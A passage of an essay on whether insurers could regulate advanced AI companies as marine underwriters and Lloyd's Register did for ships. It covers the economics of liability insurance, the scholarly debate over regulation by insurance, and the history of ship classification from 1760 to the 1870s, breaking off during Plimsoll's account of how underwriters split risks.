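# Insurers and Classification Bodies as Regulators of Advanced AI

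## How insurance can change safety, and when it does not

A classification society is a private body that writes technical rules for ships, inspects ships against them and certifies those that comply. These societies grew out of a register of ships' condition that marine underwriters in London paid for in the eighteenth century, because they lost money when a rotten ship they had insured sank. Some legal scholars and some companies that sell insurance now propose that insurers do something similar for artificial intelligence (AI) by setting safety standards for the companies that build or use it, checking whether they comply, and charging more to those that do not. Whether this could work depends on how insurance affects the care its buyers take. Scholars have long disagreed about this, because insurance can make people more careless as well as more careful.

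### Liability insurance

A liability insurer pays the damages that a policyholder owes to other people, up to a maximum called the policy limit. In return, the policyholder pays a premium in advance. Insurers pass some of their risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, so that a single bad year does not ruin them.

Lawmakers once distrusted liability insurance because they worried that damages would no longer deter anyone who could buy cover against them. Shavell recounts in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) that several European countries objected to its sale, some of them into the twentieth century, and that the Soviet Union banned it. Liability insurers nonetheless came to pay most damages in the United States, about $61 billion of some $65 billion in 1990. The pressure that courts put on companies to be careful therefore reaches them mostly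 through their insurers.

Insurance can create moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care because someone else pays for the loss. A second problem, adverse selection, arises before a policy is sold. The riskiest customers are the most eager to buy, and an insurer that cannot tell them from the rest will charge them too little and everyone else too much, so safer customers buy less cover or leave. Both problems come from knowing too little about the policyholder, so insurers spend money to learn more.

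Whether insurance improves safety also depends heavily on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Under negligence, an insurer can therefore reduce claim costs either by making accidents rarer or by making carelessness harder to prove, for instance by keeping damaging findings out of the record. It may prefer the second approach where legal work costs less than safety engineering.

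### The insurer's tools

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue list the ways insurers influence safety, beginning with the premium. An insurer questions applicants at length, verifies some of their answers and charges the careful ones less. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to see how a landfill is built. In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they compare this pricing to a tax on harm. The policyholder sees a price for each level of safety and buys the precautions that save more than they cost. A government rule usually imposes the same precaution on everyone, including companies for which it costs more than it saves.

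Insurers can also make the policyholder pay part of each loss, either the first portion (a deductible) or a percentage. They can inspect during the policy, make cover conditional on particular precautions, or refuse to insure. Refusal is most powerful where a law or a lender requires cover, because the company cannot go ahead without it. After an accident, the insurer investigates and can dispute the claim if the policyholder broke the terms or lied on the application. Checking applications closely only when a claim arrives is cheap, as Ben-Shahar and Logue point out, and the prospect of that check gives every applicant a reason to answer truthfully.

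Some of the tools affect a whole industry. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models and publishes ratings, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Property insurers wrote many of the fire standards that builders and lawmakers later adopted. An insurer with many customers can also reward precautions that benefit other people. The Cato Institute version describes Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. No single owner has a reason to pay for that benefit, but insurers often take 20% off the premium of an owner who installs one. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (2012), give a similar list of seven activities, from risk-based pricing to engagement with public regulators.

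Insurers have a financial motive to reduce risk. Once the policyholder has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss that does not happen, and an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can lower its prices and take customers from its rivals. But insurers also need some risk to remain, because without it nobody would need insurance. Avraham and Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), argue that insurers acting together profit when risks persist and might use their lobbying power to preserve those risks. Other scholars dispute this.

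### An example with numbers

Suppose an owner has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a precaution costing $200,000 a year halves that chance. Suppose also that premiums equal the expected loss (the probability times the amount), with nothing added for the insurer's expenses or profit. The precaution cuts the expected loss from $1 million to $500,000 a year, so society gains $300,000 a year if the owner takes it, but whether the owner does depends on who pays for the losses.

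| Owner's position | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay the whole loss | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | Yes |
| Fully insured at a flat premium | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | No |
| Fully insured, premium reflects the precaution | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | Yes |
| Insured for half the loss, no inspection | $750,000 | $700,000 | Yes |
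| Uninsured, with only $3 million to lose | $300,000 | $350,000 | No |

The flat premium is a pure case of moral hazard because the owner pays $1 million with or without the precaution and recovers none of its cost. Lowering the premium by $500,000 for owners who take the precaution fully restores the incentive. But the insurer must be able to verify the precaution, and an inspection that costs more than the $300,000 surplus would wipe out the gain.

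If the policy covers only half the loss, the insurer does not need to inspect. The owner has $5 million of its own money at risk, so taking the precaution saves it $250,000 in expected loss, which is enough to make the precaution worthwhile. An insurer that foresees this can charge only $250,000 for the policy. In Shavell's model, buyers tend to choose partial cover of this kind when insurers cannot observe care. But they keep a risk they would rather have insured, and they may still take less care than would be ideal.

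The owner with $3 million is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full the damages it may cause. Halving the chance of losing $3 million is worth only $150,000 to this owner, so it skips the precaution and leaves victims to bear the other $7 million if the accident happens. It also has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the premium would cover damages it could never have paid. In Shavell's analysis, a law requiring full cover would make the owner take the precaution if the insurer could observe it and adjust the premium accordingly. If the insurer could not, the law would remove what incentive the owner had, and a ban on insurance might do more for safety.

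### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that private insurers can, and sometimes do, regulate conduct better than government. They argue that insurers have more information and lose money when they set prices wrongly, whereas an official who sets a bad standard may lose nothing. They grant that insurers' incentives will not always match society's.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who both teach insurance law, replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Their main objection is that the effect of insurance on safety should be measured against having no insurance at all. In the example, the owner whose premium reflects the precaution behaves exactly as the same owner would have without insurance. The insurer's inspections only prevent the carelessness that its own policy would have caused, so nobody is safer. Abraham and Schwarcz call this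 damage control and argue that most of the tools usually listed achieve no more than that. Insurers also have little incentive to go further, because one that spends money on making a policyholder safer may lose that policyholder at the next renewal to a rival that did not spend it and can charge less.

A good deal of evidence supports the sceptics, who doubt that insurance makes people act more safely. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance in American data on traffic deaths. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2006) found that insurers of company directors often do little to limit the misconduct they insure. Shauhin Talesh (2015) found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. Insurers have a great deal to lose from climate risk, yet *Collective Coverage* (Schwarcz 2026) describes their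 record in promoting adaptation as mixed. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) extends the sceptical argument to AI.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) accepts the point about the baseline and builds a test on it. The test is whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect, and calls it a net hazard effect when the moral hazard is larger. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, although the company did not fund the research and Trout finished it before joining.

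Trout's test has two steps, the first of which concerns owners' incentives before anyone buys a policy. An insurer can improve safety only where something has already weakened those incentives, as with the judgment-proof owner in the example. Trout lists several other distortions. Companies underinvest in safety research when competitors can copy the results, and they neglect a reputation that the whole industry shares. Some expect a government rescue. Managers tend to ignore very unlikely disasters, and young companies have had little chance to learn better. Insurers have less room to improve safety where the victims are customers, who can take their business elsewhere, than where they are bystanders. On this reasoning, insurers have most to offer against rare, very large accidents that hurt third parties.

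The second step is whether insurers would use that room. Trout finds that they put more work into a few large policies than into many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that limits above roughly $100 million attract a disproportionate share of attention. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, as even Abraham and Schwarcz concede, and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) have the best record. Competition can discourage insurers from spending on prevention, because their rivals share the benefit. A monopoly insurer avoids that problem but may create another under a negligence rule. Courts tend to judge care by industry practice, so an insurer covering the whole industry could hold claims down by letting standards stay low. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

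Results from pollution insurance fit the test fairly well. In the studies that Trout collects, cover for small, frequent releases sometimes made matters worse or helped only slightly, while cover for catastrophic releases, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appeared to reduce them. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) found that American drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Those drivers were already safer than average, so compulsory monitoring might not improve other drivers' safety as much.

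Some of the historical evidence is weaker than its proponents suggest. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with a large part in halving American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after the states had made employers liable. Machinery, labour law and the kinds of work people did were also changing in those years, so the overall decline does not show how much insurers contributed. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite narrower evidence that tying each employer's premium to its own injury record improved safety, mainly at larger firms. This supports the claim that insurance pricing can reduce injuries, but it does not show how much of the decline pricing explains.

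### Conditions to check in each case

The dispute is therefore about circumstances, and five of them decide most cases.

An insurer works to prevent only the losses it would have to pay for. If the law does not make a company liable for a harm, its liability insurer has no reason to try to prevent that harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's working group on frontier AI models that insurance would probably not work without liability. An insurer also has no reason to try to prevent losses that the policy excludes, or any part of a loss above the policy limit.

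Trout regards insurers as credible judges of safety because a wrong judgment costs them money. That reason does not apply to an inspector that bears none of the loss and is paid by the company it inspects, which can switch to a more lenient inspector. A captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, bears the loss but answers to the company it is supposed to check.

To reward a precaution, an insurer has to know that it works and be able to observe it at a cost below what it saves. Fast-changing technology makes it harder to know what works, because last year's claims are little help in predicting next year's. An insurer can still charge by the volume of activity, which is easier to measure. That discourages excessive activity but doesn't reward care.

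**Whether losses are independent.** Insurers rely on their customers' losses not happening all at once. If an insurer covered a hundred owners like the one in the example, all taking the precaution and with independent losses, it would pay about $50 million in an average year. If a shared cause made them all fail together, it would pay nothing in nineteen years out of twenty and $1 billion in the other.

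**Whether anyone can pay the largest loss.** An insurer that a catastrophe would bankrupt is judgment-proof, so it has less incentive to prevent one, like the $3 million owner. Regulators require insurers to hold capital against this, and insurers usually exclude the biggest risks. When they do cover such a risk, they cannot wait for claims data, and Trout finds that they put serious effort into modelling and inspection. Insurers therefore often decline to cover the accidents for which their supervision would be most valuable.

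## The ship registers of 1760 to 1834

A marine underwriter in eighteenth-century London took a premium, usually a few per cent of the value insured, and promised to pay if the ship or its cargo did not arrive. The right premium depended partly on things anyone could find out, such as the destination, the season and whether Britain was at war. It also depended on the condition of the ship, which the owner knew and the underwriter usually did not. An underwriter could inspect a ship in the Thames, but had only hearsay about one in Whitby or Jamaica. Some owners lied about age and repairs, so underwriters faced an early form of adverse selection.

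Many of the underwriters did business at a coffee house that Edward Lloyd had founded in the previous century, which was a centre for shipping news. The Society for the Registry of Shipping formed there in 1760 and published its first book, a list of ships with a grade for each, in 1764. Before that, according to the 2019 University of Oxford case study *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*, no single source recorded how well a ship was built and what had happened to it since. Subscriptions to the book helped pay surveyors to inspect hulls and equipment, and one inspection could now serve every subscriber.

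Two organisations still carry Lloyd's name. Lloyd's of London is an insurance market, where underwriters accept risks and pay claims. The Society, which took the name Lloyd's Register in 1834, grades ships but does not insure them. In the eighteenth century the two were hard to tell apart. Almost all eleven members of the Society's committee were underwriters, and its chairman, John Julius Angerstein, had also chaired Lloyd's. When the underwriters moved to rooms in the Royal Exchange in the 1770s, the Society went with them.

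The people who set the grading rules therefore lost money when a grade was too generous, which is the incentive Trout looks for in a private regulator. Owners paid nothing to have a ship listed, so a surveyor had no fee to protect by grading generously. But the Society also kept its grades from shipowners. At first, only members of Lloyd's could use the book, and a subscriber who showed it to an outsider faced a fine.

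### The grades

The first book gave each ship a line with its present and former names, master, owner, home port, destination, tonnage, guns, place and year of build, and grade. The tonnages were round numbers until Parliament made registration compulsory in 1786, and many were probably guesses, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Researching the earliest Register of Ships*. Ships could also be hard to tell apart, since the 1805 book listed 240 called Mary.

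Each grade had two parts, one for the hull and one for the masts, rigging and other equipment. The Society changed the symbols several times, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Classification symbols 1764-1994* lists the changes by edition.

| Edition | Hull, best to worst | Equipment, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1764 | A, E, I, O, U | G, M, B (good, middling, bad) |
| 1768–69 | a, b, c | 1, 2, 3 |
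| 1775–76 | A, E, I, O, U | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1797–99, underwriters' book | M, G, L, Q, Z | 8, 4 |
| 1799, shipowners' rival book | A, E, I, O | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1800, underwriters' book | A, E, I, O, U | 1, 2 |

The phrase "A1" comes from the top grade in the 1775–76 edition, the first to combine a capital letter with a number. The 1768 edition had used numbers with small letters, so its best ships were graded "a1". The Society seems to have published nothing between 1771 and 1775, judging by the editions listed in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Lloyd’s Register sources available to researchers*, so an earlier book containing "A1" is unlikely to turn up. Accounts differ on when the Society began using numbers. The Oxford case study implies that it used both letters and numbers from the start, and one passage in the Foundation's guide puts numbers in the 1764 book, but the guide's own key to that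 book shows G, M or B for the equipment.

### The rule of 1797 and the Red Book

In 1797 the Society changed the basis of the grades. A ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years, while an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. More than 40% of that year's new ships came from ports outside London. Canadian ships also did better than British ships from outside London. From 1798 the book printed each ship's age instead of its year of build, so printers had to reset the type for every ship each year, which introduced many errors.

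Suppose two builders launched identical ships in 1790, one on the Thames and one on the Tyne. By 1799 the Tyne ship would have left the first class, while the Thames ship would have had four more years in it. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation guide, no repairs could restore a ship's A1 class once it had passed its age limit. Some owners ordered new ships they did not otherwise need to have one in the top class. This wasted scarce timber and left too many ships competing for cargo.

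Shipowners in the northern ports were especially angry. In 1799 a new Society of Merchants, Shipowners and Underwriters published a competing register, called the Red Book after its cover. The older register became known as the Green Book. In the Red Book's preface, the society complained that the underwriters behind the Green Book had changed everything "without consulting the Subscribers at large" and predicted that their rules would go far towards destroying British shipping.

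In 1800 the Green Book had 233 subscribers and the Red Book 125. A year later the Red Book listed more ships, although most ships appeared in both. The underwriters, who published the Green Book, withdrew some of their changes and in 1810 cut their fee to match their rival's. They then lost an average of £500 a year for about two decades, and their funds fell from £12,000 to £2,000. In 1829 they raised the subscription from eight guineas to ten. By 1833 they had 163 subscribers and £1,000 left, while the Red Book had 75 subscribers and the shipowners were keeping it going with their own money. Together the two books had lost a third of their subscribers since 1800, and they merged in 1834.

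The Oxford case study concludes that competition made the grades less accurate. Contemporaries complained that standards varied from port to port and that nobody supervised the surveyors properly, and an owner with a grade in each book could cite the higher one. But nobody measured accuracy at the time, and most of the Society's early papers were lost, reputedly in a fire at the Royal Exchange in 1838. Part of the decline also came from the Green Book having fewer underwriters to sell to. *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar, 2021) reports that Lloyd's lost a third of its members by 1830, during a postwar slump in shipping and under stamp duties six times as high as Hamburg's.

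The shipowners, meanwhile, still graded ships by age. Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, in *The Lloyd’s Register Archive*, describe the Red Book's classes in 1809. A first-class ship could safely carry dry cargo, and it kept that class for a fixed number of years, from twelve for Indian teak down to four for Nova Scotian fir. After that it could enter the second class if a survey found it in perfect condition. A third-class ship had defects or poor maintenance and was fit only for goods that seawater would not spoil, and a fourth-class ship was unsafe for foreign voyages. These time limits took more account of materials than the London rule had, but an old ship still could not be first class, however well kept.

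Wilcox and colleagues also counted the ships in each grade. In 1809 the Red Book put 53% of its 12,233 ships in the first class and 42% in the second. By 1833 it listed 15,670 ships, with 37% in the first class and 61% in the second. The first-class share could have fallen without ships getting worse, because a rule that demotes every ship on a fixed date lowers that share whenever owners keep their ships longer.

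### Buckingham's charge

In 1836 the House of Commons appointed a select committee to find out why shipwrecks were increasing. It heard 33 witnesses, including the secretary of Lloyd's Register and one of its surveyors (Probert, 1999, *The Humanitarian, Technical and Political Response to Shipwreck*). Its report listed ten main causes, including the system of marine insurance, which the committee's chairman, James Silk Buckingham, thought mattered more than all the rest. He made this argument to the Commons in March 1837, when he asked for a bill to create a government Marine Board (recorded in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates).

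Buckingham told the House that the country was losing at least a thousand seamen and £3 million of property a year. He was using rounded figures. According to a later debate in Hansard, the committee had counted 2,686 deaths and £8.51 million in losses for the three years from 1833 to 1835, or about 900 deaths and £2.8 million a year.

Buckingham's argument began with moral hazard. Merchants and shipowners who had insured a cargo or ship for its full value no longer cared whether it arrived. Given that indifference, the age rule led to bad shipbuilding. Merchants chose the newest ships because goods in them got the lowest premiums. Builders found that buyers wanted new ships more than good ones, so they built cheaply. Owners knew that a ship past its first-class term would not get good freight, so they bought the cheapest hull that would last the term. According to Buckingham, nobody competed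 any longer to build the strongest ship.

Age has advantages as a measure because it is easy to check and wooden ships rot. But once freight and premiums depended on age, an owner gained much more from having a newer ship than from having a stronger one. Suppose a builder on the Tyne could make a hull that would last twenty years for a third more than one that would last ten. Under the London rule, both would leave the first class after eight. An insurer that relied on the class alone would charge both owners the same premium, and the one who had paid for the better ship would get no discount for it.

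Kelly and colleagues point out that underwriters' prices reflected the type of ship and the reputations of its owner and master, as well as the ship's class. Underwriters also usually paid only part of a loss. One company's deductible was 16%, so even an owner insured for the full value bore some of the loss.

Buckingham's speech also wrongly treats the shipowners' book as the older of the two and as free of the age rule. The underwriters' book was 35 years older, and both used age. Buckingham argued that underwriters wanted shipwrecks, because frequent losses kept premiums high. Avraham and Porat make a similar argument about modern insurers that act together, but the underwriters at Lloyd's were not acting together in that way. A broker told a parliamentary committee of 1810 that they undercut one another so hard that the best were leaving the business.

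Buckingham said in his speech that the ships of the Royal Navy and the East India Company, which had held the monopoly of British trade with Asia, were never insured, and that they had grown safer while other ships grew worse. This comparison cannot show that insurance made the difference. The Company's ships were indeed much safer. Kelly and colleagues put their losses at 0.6% a voyage in the 1820s, against about 3% for the other ships sailing to Asia. But the Company was rich, and it used larger ships with bigger crews and better instruments. Its trade also involved insurance. London insurers quoted premiums for voyages in its ships through much of the eighteenth century, and from 1780 the underwriters' register carried an appendix about them, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Lloyd's Register of Ships online*.

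### Whether sailing became more dangerous

Kelly and colleagues, economic historians, argue that shipping had become much safer, whereas Buckingham's case assumed it had become more dangerous. They collected premiums for summer voyages from London in peacetime, mostly from published price lists, and counted the ships reported lost in Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, in 1784–86 and 1824–26. To exclude ships that crews had refloated, they looked for the reported losses in the register two years later. About a quarter of those they could trace were still in service.

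Premiums below are percentages of the value insured, and losses are percentages of voyages. The place in brackets is the destination for which insurers quoted the premium.

| Route | Premium, 1783–85 | Premium, 1820s | Loss rate, 1784–86 | Loss rate, 1824–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Indies and Africa (Jamaica) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| United States (New York) | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Mediterranean (Leghorn) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
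| Iberia and Biscay (Lisbon) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Canada | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Baltic (Riga) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| North Sea (Hamburg) | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The best evidence comes from the route to the United States, where premiums and losses both fell by roughly half. Since the two figures come from separate sources, cheaper insurance alone cannot explain the change. The West Indian loss rate fell further, but the earlier figure includes slaving voyages by way of Africa, which were much riskier and which Britain had since outlawed. The premium to Jamaica, which almost certainly refers to direct voyages, fell by 40%.

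Premiums are a poor guide to risk on the northern routes. Premiums for voyages to Hamburg and Riga fell by more than half while losses rose, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that competition from insurers in Hamburg pushed London's prices down. They attribute the rise in Baltic losses to a longer sailing season. In the 1780s a third of those losses were reported between December and April, when ice was a danger, and by the 1820s the share was 62%. Losses on Canadian routes rose because of a new and dangerous timber trade. Kelly and colleagues don't explain why the loss rate in the North Sea doubled from a very low level.

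In 1834 Lloyd's List reported only about two-thirds of the foreign-trade losses that can now be identified. Its network of correspondents had been growing, so it probably missed a larger share in the 1780s. If so, the true improvement was greater than the table shows.

Buckingham was right that more ships were sinking. On the seven routes in the table, losses rose from 418 in the first three-year period to 787 in the second. But traffic had also roughly doubled, so the average risk seems to have hardly changed. Dividing the losses by the number of voyages that the published rates imply gives a risk of a little under 1% a voyage in both periods, though this is approximate because the rates are rounded. The crossing to New York had become about twice as safe, while the route to Canada had become more dangerous and its traffic had grown roughly fivefold.

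Buckingham's totals overstated the trend in another way. In his speech, he compared an average of 557 ships lost a year between 1793 and 1829 with more than a thousand "lost, or damaged" in 1829 alone. By his own breakdown, at least 369 of the ships in the 1829 total had been refloated, raised or brought into port.

Two gaps in the modern study leave part of the charge unanswered. Its loss figures stop in 1826, but Buckingham was mostly describing the decade after that. It also omits the coastal trade, which Lloyd's List covered badly and which accounted for about half of the casualties in 1829. Some of Buckingham's worst figures came from that trade, including one correspondent's report that a port on the Tyne had lost 250 of its 1,000 ships in four years. But according to the Foundation's guide, many of the coal ships on that coast probably never appeared in the registers before 1834, so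 a grading rule is unlikely to have weakened them.

### What made ocean voyages safer

Kelly and colleagues name several causes of the improvement, and classification is not among them. Copper sheathing protected hulls from shipworm, and the share of ships in the register that had it rose from 3% in 1786 to 36% in 1830–31. Iron brackets replaced the wooden ones that held the deck to the hull. About 35% of the larger ships in the register had them by 1831–32, up from 1% or 2% in 1818. Some builders also adopted the flush deck, a continuous deck that made a ship stronger and easier to keep watertight. The East India Company's chief surveyor, Gabriel Snodgrass, had pioneered both iron brackets and the flush deck.

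Other causes had nothing to do with the ship itself. Most wrecks happened near land, so better charts probably saved many ships. John Hamilton Moore, a retired mariner, sold about 5,000 copies of a chart of the English Channel between 1786 and 1792, and had already written the first navigation manual that ordinary captains could follow. The number of lighthouses in the United Kingdom rose from about 15 in the mid-eighteenth century to 118 in 1830. Chronometers, which are usually given the credit, were too expensive and unreliable for most merchant ships until the 1840s. Kelly and colleagues do not estimate how much any of these changes contributed.

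Classification can therefore explain at most a small part of the improvement in safety. Grading hulls could not improve charts or build lighthouses. It might have encouraged owners to fit copper or iron, because the registers recorded both and underwriters could have charged less for ships that had them, but whether they did is unknown. A proper test would compare the losses of ships with different grades in the same trade, which Kelly and colleagues did not attempt. Ocean voyages grew safer during decades when the registers were losing money and their top grade depended heavily on age. The age rule may still have done harm, if stronger ships would have made the improvement larger.

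The Canadian timber trade shows another problem with the grades, which did not reflect the danger to crews. Timber ships were often old, and they carried part of their cargo on deck, which made them liable to capsize. Underwriters knew the danger and charged from 3% in spring to 10% in autumn, but the ships kept sailing, and 226 of them sank between 1836 and 1838. A low grade did not keep a ship in port. The Red Book had allowed third-class ships to carry goods that seawater would not spoil, and timber was an obvious choice. The grades indicated whether a cargo was likely to arrive dry, because the policies covered ships and cargoes but not crews. A timber ship could fill with water and stay afloat for weeks, and on some of them the survivors resorted to cannibalism. Parliament banned deck cargoes in 1839.

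## Surveyors and building rules after 1834, and the ships they missed

The merger of 1834 settled the quarrel over who controlled the grades by giving merchants, shipowners and underwriters eight seats each on the governing committee of Lloyd's Register. The first elected chairman, David Carruthers, had connections on both sides, and Thomas Chapman, who chaired the society from 1835 to 1881, was himself a merchant, shipowner and underwriter. According to the University of Oxford case study, the society cut the subscription to three guineas a year and attracted 721 subscribers, about three times as many as the two old registers had in 1833.

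The old registers had listed ships free of charge, but the new society charged owners for surveys, which gave it a reason to please them. Its constitution gave some protection against this, because shipowners held only a third of the seats, and the merchants and underwriters stood to lose money if bad ships got good grades. The society also had no shareholders, and when fees exceeded costs, it raised its surveyors' pay and then cut the fees.

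### The surveyors

Lloyd's Register employed 63 surveyors in its first year, according to the University of Glasgow's *Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. The Oxford study counts only 13, probably because the rest worked part-time and ran other businesses with the committee's consent. The 13 earned £150 to £200 a year on average, while a skilled city worker earned about £50. The Principal Surveyor earned £500. A well-paid surveyor had more to lose by taking a bribe. The society also barred surveyors from investing in any ship they inspected.

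The Oxford study adds that the society often moved surveyors between ports to keep them from growing too close to local builders. The society's employment records suggest otherwise, at least for the early years. *Local knowledge, global change* (Jones, 2023) found that the vast majority of the surveyors hired in the 1830s spent their whole surveying careers in one port, and that several had already lived there. John Brunton, whom the society appointed at Sunderland in 1834, was a local shipbuilder who had almost gone bankrupt the year before, and the surveyor at Portsmouth continued to work as a coal merchant. Such men knew the local yards well, but they were inspecting their neighbours' work. The society phased out its part-time posts.

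Separating the survey from the decision on class was a better safeguard. From 1835, a Classification Committee of underwriters and shipowners in London read each surveyor's report and assigned the class, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Safety at sea*. A surveyor who wanted to help a friend had to falsify the report or leave something out. The committee could not easily detect an omission, though, because it knew the ship only from the report.

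### How a ship got its class and kept it

Samuel Plimsoll, the MP for Derby, described the survey procedure in 1873 in an appeal to the public for safer ships. An owner who wanted the best terms paid a shilling a ton for surveys during construction. The surveyor first came when the frame was complete but still bare, so that every timber was visible. He returned after the builders had put in the deck beams but before they laid the decks. The builders also had to leave gaps in the inner planking so that he could examine the bottom of the hull. He came a third time when the ship was finished but not yet painted.

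Surveyors had to make these visits early because planking hid bad work. Plimsoll described sham bolts, which shipwrights called "devils". Some had a copper head on an iron shaft, and others had no shaft. One of the society's surveyors had found 73 of them in a single ship.

In 1834 the society first published rules showing builders what its surveyors would look for. Later editions covered even the ageing and salting of seventeen kinds of timber. Ships built to the rules needed fewer inspections and cost less to insure. The society marked other new ships "experimental" in its register, a label that made insurers nervous.

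A new wooden ship that passed its survey could be classed A1 for a fixed number of years, from four or five for fir up to twelve for English oak or teak. The surveyor examined it again halfway through. At the end of the term the owner could ask for another survey and, if the ship passed, keep the class for a further period, usually two-thirds as long as the first. This softened the society's earlier age limit, which no repair could extend. Each later survey was stricter than the last, and a ship that no longer met the standard moved down through the lower classes.

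| Class | Cargo the ship was fit to carry | Voyages |
|---|---|---|
| A | Goods that sea water would spoil | Any length |
| A, printed in red | Goods that sea water would spoil | Any length |
| Æ | Goods that sea water would spoil | Within Europe |
| E | Goods that sea water would not spoil | Any length |
| I | Goods that sea water would not spoil | Short |

A ship that had run through all five became "unclassed". The society could also suspend a class. The owners of one steamer sued over a suspension in 1878 and lost. The judge said the society's chief duty was "not to shipowners, but to the public" who relied on its classification.

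A ship's class affected its premium because underwriters looked the ship up in the register before quoting. Class also affected the sale price, and Plimsoll reported that ships surveyed during construction sold for more because people who knew little about ships could now invest in them safely. Builders could therefore expect some return on better timber, which they could not under the London rule of 1797.

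Owners took up the system quickly, with the society issuing 271 certificates in 1837 and 1,206 in 1842. This growth shows that owners valued the society's approval, but it is little evidence that ships became safer. Probert puts deaths from shipwreck at about 830 a year when officials first counted them in the 1850s, and figures that Plimsoll reprinted for deaths near the coast between 1861 and 1871 average about 800 a year. The number of people drowning had not obviously changed, though the two counts may not cover quite the same waters. Traffic was also growing, so the risk of each voyage may well have fallen.

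### Iron and steel

The register listed its first two iron ships in 1838 and marked both "experimental". The society issued provisional rules for iron in 1854 and full rules a year later. For about seventeen years, an owner could get an iron ship into the register, but its builder had no published standard to follow. Rules for steel took even longer. In 1863 the committee refused to class a proposed steel ship because its surveyors thought the metal brittle and untrustworthy. It accepted steel in 1867, again as experimental, and published rules for it in 1888. By that year, according to the Oxford study, 90% of the ships it classed were steel.

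The society had good reason to wait before writing rules. Builders followed its rules in order to get a class, so a rule written too early might have stopped them from trying anything better. A mistake in the rules would also have given the same weakness to ships from every yard that used them. The society let builders experiment and had its surveyors report on the results, sometimes with sketches where words were not enough. It then turned the most successful methods into rules.

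Waiting also had drawbacks. A ship with a better design was still labelled "experimental", and its owner might pay more for insurance as a result. In Liverpool, where iron ships were increasingly common, underwriters thought there was too little guidance on how to build and maintain them. They started a rival register in 1862, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Liverpool Underwriters' Register for Iron Vessels*. Shipbuilders sat on its committee alongside underwriters and shipowners. The register surveyed iron ships every four years if its surveyors had watched them being built, and every two years if not.

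Lloyd's Register revised its own rules for iron ships in 1863. The timing suggests that competition hastened the revision, although the Register may have been planning it anyway. The rivalry lasted until 1885, when the two registers merged. Witnesses told a royal commission in 1873 that competition between registers was harmful because owners could apply to whichever offered their ship the best class. Competition could plausibly both speed up rule changes and help owners avoid strict rules.

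Nobody seems to have compared the losses of experimental ships with those of ships built to the rules, so it is hard to say whether seventeen years was too long. The society's later conduct suggests that some of the delay was avoidable. The merchants, underwriters and shipowners who approved its rules knew little about shipbuilding and depended on the Principal Surveyor's advice. They did not set up a technical committee to draw on the knowledge of shipbuilders, steelmakers and engineers until 1891. The society's surveyors later consulted engineers, including Rudolf Diesel, about diesel engines, and it published rules for them in 1914, when only 47 diesel ships existed or were under construction.

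### The ships without a class

Classification was voluntary, and most ships were not classed. Plimsoll counted 25,892 ships registered in British ports at the beginning of 1872. Lloyd's Register classed 10,417 of them and the Liverpool register 908, which left 14,567, or 56%, unclassed.

Some of the unclassed ships were excellent. According to the University of Glasgow guide, the register left out the ships of Cunard, the Atlantic passenger line, because they exceeded its standards. The Board of Trade, the government department responsible for shipping, already surveyed passenger ships twice a year. But other unclassed ships had run through all their classes, or had owners who had never wanted them surveyed.

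Plimsoll described one ship that was in bad repair when its owners applied to Lloyd's Register for a class. The surveyor reported that it was unfit for sea, the owners would not pay for the repairs, and the society refused to class it. The owners loaded it in London anyway and sent it across the Atlantic. When the crew discovered its condition and refused to go beyond Deal, on the Kent coast, magistrates sent them to prison for breaking their contracts. The owners found a second crew, and the ship disappeared with all of them.

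### Why underwriters insured them

Plimsoll expected his readers to ask why insurers allowed this, since they paid for the losses. He began his answer by explaining that Lloyd's split each risk among many underwriters. A broker wrote the details of the ship and voyage on a slip and carried it from table to table, and each underwriter signed for a small share. On one policy for a steamship sailing from the Clyde to Hong Kong, 45 underwriters shared a risk of £5,500, and none stood to lose more than £150. The premium was 3.5%, so even the largest share earned only about five guineas.

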